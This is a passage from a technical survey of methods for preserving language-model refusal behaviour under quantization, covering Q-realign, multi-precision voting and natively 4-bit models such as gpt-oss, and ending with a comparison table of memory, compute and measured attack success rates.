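The hats mark quantized values, and λ sets the strength of the safety term. The quantized layer should reproduce the original output on harmless requests and move the activations further onto the harmful side of the probe's boundary on harmful ones. A request with a score of −2 adds 2.13λ to the loss, and one with a score of +2 adds 0.13λ. The software can adjust only how it scales the channels and where it cuts off the largest weights. At 8 bits, rounding changes little and the scaling nearly cancels out, so most of the effect probably comes from cutting off the largest weights.

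Tan and colleagues fine-tuned three models on Alpaca instructions, with harmful examples making up 10% of the data, and then applied the method with 8-bit weights and activations. They measured accuracy on MMLU, a collection of exam questions.

| Model | ASR, fine-tuned (%) | ASR, Q-realign (%) | Accuracy, fine-tuned (%) | Accuracy, Q-realign (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 44.2 | 8.7 | 48.3 | 47.8 |
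| Gemma-2-9B | 67.1 | 4.0 | 68.8 | 66.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.4 | 5.8 | 74.3 | 72.8 |

With 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, the attack success rate against Llama was 13.6% and the model's accuracy was 45.4%. With both at 4 bits, accuracy fell to 28.4%. The attack success rate also fell, to 2.9%, but only because the model's output was largely incoherent.

The quantization step used 150 harmful and 50 harmless requests and no written replies. It took 1.4 GPU hours for a model with 7 billion weights. It used 7 GB of memory, much less than training needs, because the software handles one layer at a time. The balance of the data matters, as an even split of harmful and harmless requests left Llama's ASR at 15.8%.

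These results are better evidence about refusal than CAQ's, because they come from replies to harmful requests. Exam accuracy would not reveal over-refusal, though, and the harmless requests in the calibration data are ordinary instructions like those used for fine-tuning. The probe might classify a request about killing a frozen computer program as harmful.

Anyone who fine-tunes a model before compressing it has good reason to prefer Q-realign to hybrid precision, because hybrid precision would preserve weights that fine-tuning had already damaged. If a model refuses well at 16 bits and loses refusal only through rounding, it is unclear which method is better. The probes would still apply, but Tan and colleagues did not test that case.

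### Voting among copies at several precisions

Lu and colleagues quantize one model to several precisions, run all the copies on each question and take the majority answer. In a tie, the most precise copy decides. The method assumes that the copies make different mistakes. With Llama-2-13B-Chat at 3, 4 and 8 bits, voting did up to 5.8% better than the 16-bit model on tests of misleading wording, moral judgement and unfamiliar questions. The smaller Llama-2-7B-Chat at 16 bits did better than the voting copies.

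Together, the three quantized copies take up 15 bits per weight, almost as much as the original model, and the computer has to run all three. The 8-bit copy alone would take up about half the memory and, in most tests, refuse much as the original does.

The voting rule is also unsuitable for refusal. On most tasks, Lu and colleagues discard refusals before the vote because those tasks have a correct answer. They did not test harmful requests, but under this rule one copy that complied would outvote two that refused. If each of three copies independently complied with 10% of harmful requests, the group would comply with 27%. Counting refusals as votes would reduce that to 2.8%. Refusing whenever any copy refused would reduce it to 0.1%, but would also cause more refusals of harmless requests. Real copies of one model make many of the same mistakes, so the true figures would be closer to 10%.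 Voting might be worthwhile for someone who already runs several copies, but not as a way to save memory.

### Models released in 4-bit form

Some developers avoid the problem by training the model with its weights already rounded. According to *gpt oss*, OpenAI post-trained its open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b with the expert weights in MXFP4, a 4-bit format that takes 4.25 bits per weight including its scales. The experts are feed-forward parts of the model, only a few of which are used for each token, and they hold more than 90% of the weights.

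These models themselves use mixed precision. OpenAI lists 116.8 billion weights in 60.8 GiB for the larger model and 20.9 billion in 12.8 GiB for the smaller, or an average of 4.5 and 5.3 bits per weight. Both sizes are consistent with keeping everything outside the feed-forward parts at 16 bits, which is about 2% of the weights in the larger model and 9% in the smaller. As in llama.cpp's formats, each matrix's precision depends on its type, not on a safety score.

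Other large open models take the same approach. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking* describes a "native INT4" model. Its successor, Kimi K3, was trained with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations from supervised fine-tuning onward, according to NVIDIA.

Users benefit from such a release because they run the same weights that the developer trained to refuse, and because the developer can test the exact model they download. OpenAI ran its evaluations of gpt-oss in the 4-bit format. It is usually impossible to check whether the model refuses as well as a 16-bit version would have, because there may be no such version. Al Hakim and colleagues summarize earlier work as finding that quantization-aware training tends to weaken refusal. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, however, that training used ordinary or harmful text and came after the safety training, which is different from teaching refusal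 with the rounding in place.

Hybrid precision has nothing to restore in a model trained with rounded weights. Unpacking the weights to 16 bits gives the same few values in a larger file. The full-precision master copy that the trainer keeps would be a doubtful substitute, since the model learned to refuse with the rounded weights.

Protection could matter again if somebody changed the model. MXFP4 values are unevenly spaced (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, times a scale), so converting them to an evenly spaced 4-bit format adds new errors. For example, if the new format covered 0 to 6 in seven equal steps, a 4 would become 4.29. Fine-tuning also changes the model, and NVIDIA notes that the native 4-bit release of gpt-oss creates particular difficulties for it. Someone who fine-tunes at 16 bits has to round the result again, and the training may also have weakened refusal.

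### The options compared

The table gives extra memory relative to an ordinary 4-bit copy of the same model. For models released in 4-bit form, the developer does the computation.

| Option | Extra bits per weight | Extra computation | Data needed | Measured safety | Better than hybrid precision when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid, 60% at 16 bits | 7.2 | Scoring the weights | Harmful requests and general text | ASR near the original's in one experiment, unexplained gains in another | – |
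| Uniform 8-bit | 4 | None | None | Little change in most tests | More than a third of the weights would need 16 bits |
| 4-bit, groups of 32 | 0.5 | None | None | Qwen2.5-3B's shift fell from 6.2 to 4.1 points | The important weights are unknown or widely scattered |
| Q-resafe | About 0 | 1.2 GPU hours | Prompts and the original model | ASR from 42.2% to 1.8%, mostly fine-tuning damage | Memory is tight and training is possible |
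| CAQ | 0 | About 4 minutes more than OSTQuant | General text and the base model | Up to 2.6 points on SafetyBench, little evidence on refusal | Activations are also in 4 bits |
| Q-realign | 4 at 8 bits, 0 at 4 | 1.4 GPU hours | Harmful and harmless requests, and the safe model | ASR from 44.2% to 8.7% at 8 bits and 13.6% at 4 | Fine-tuning has already weakened refusal |
| Voting, 3, 4 and 8 bits | 11 | Three copies run on every request | None beyond calibration text | Not tested on harmful requests | Several copies are already running |
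| Released in 4-bit form | About 0 | Training with rounded weights | The developer's training data | Often no 16-bit version to compare with | The developer offers such a model and nobody alters it |
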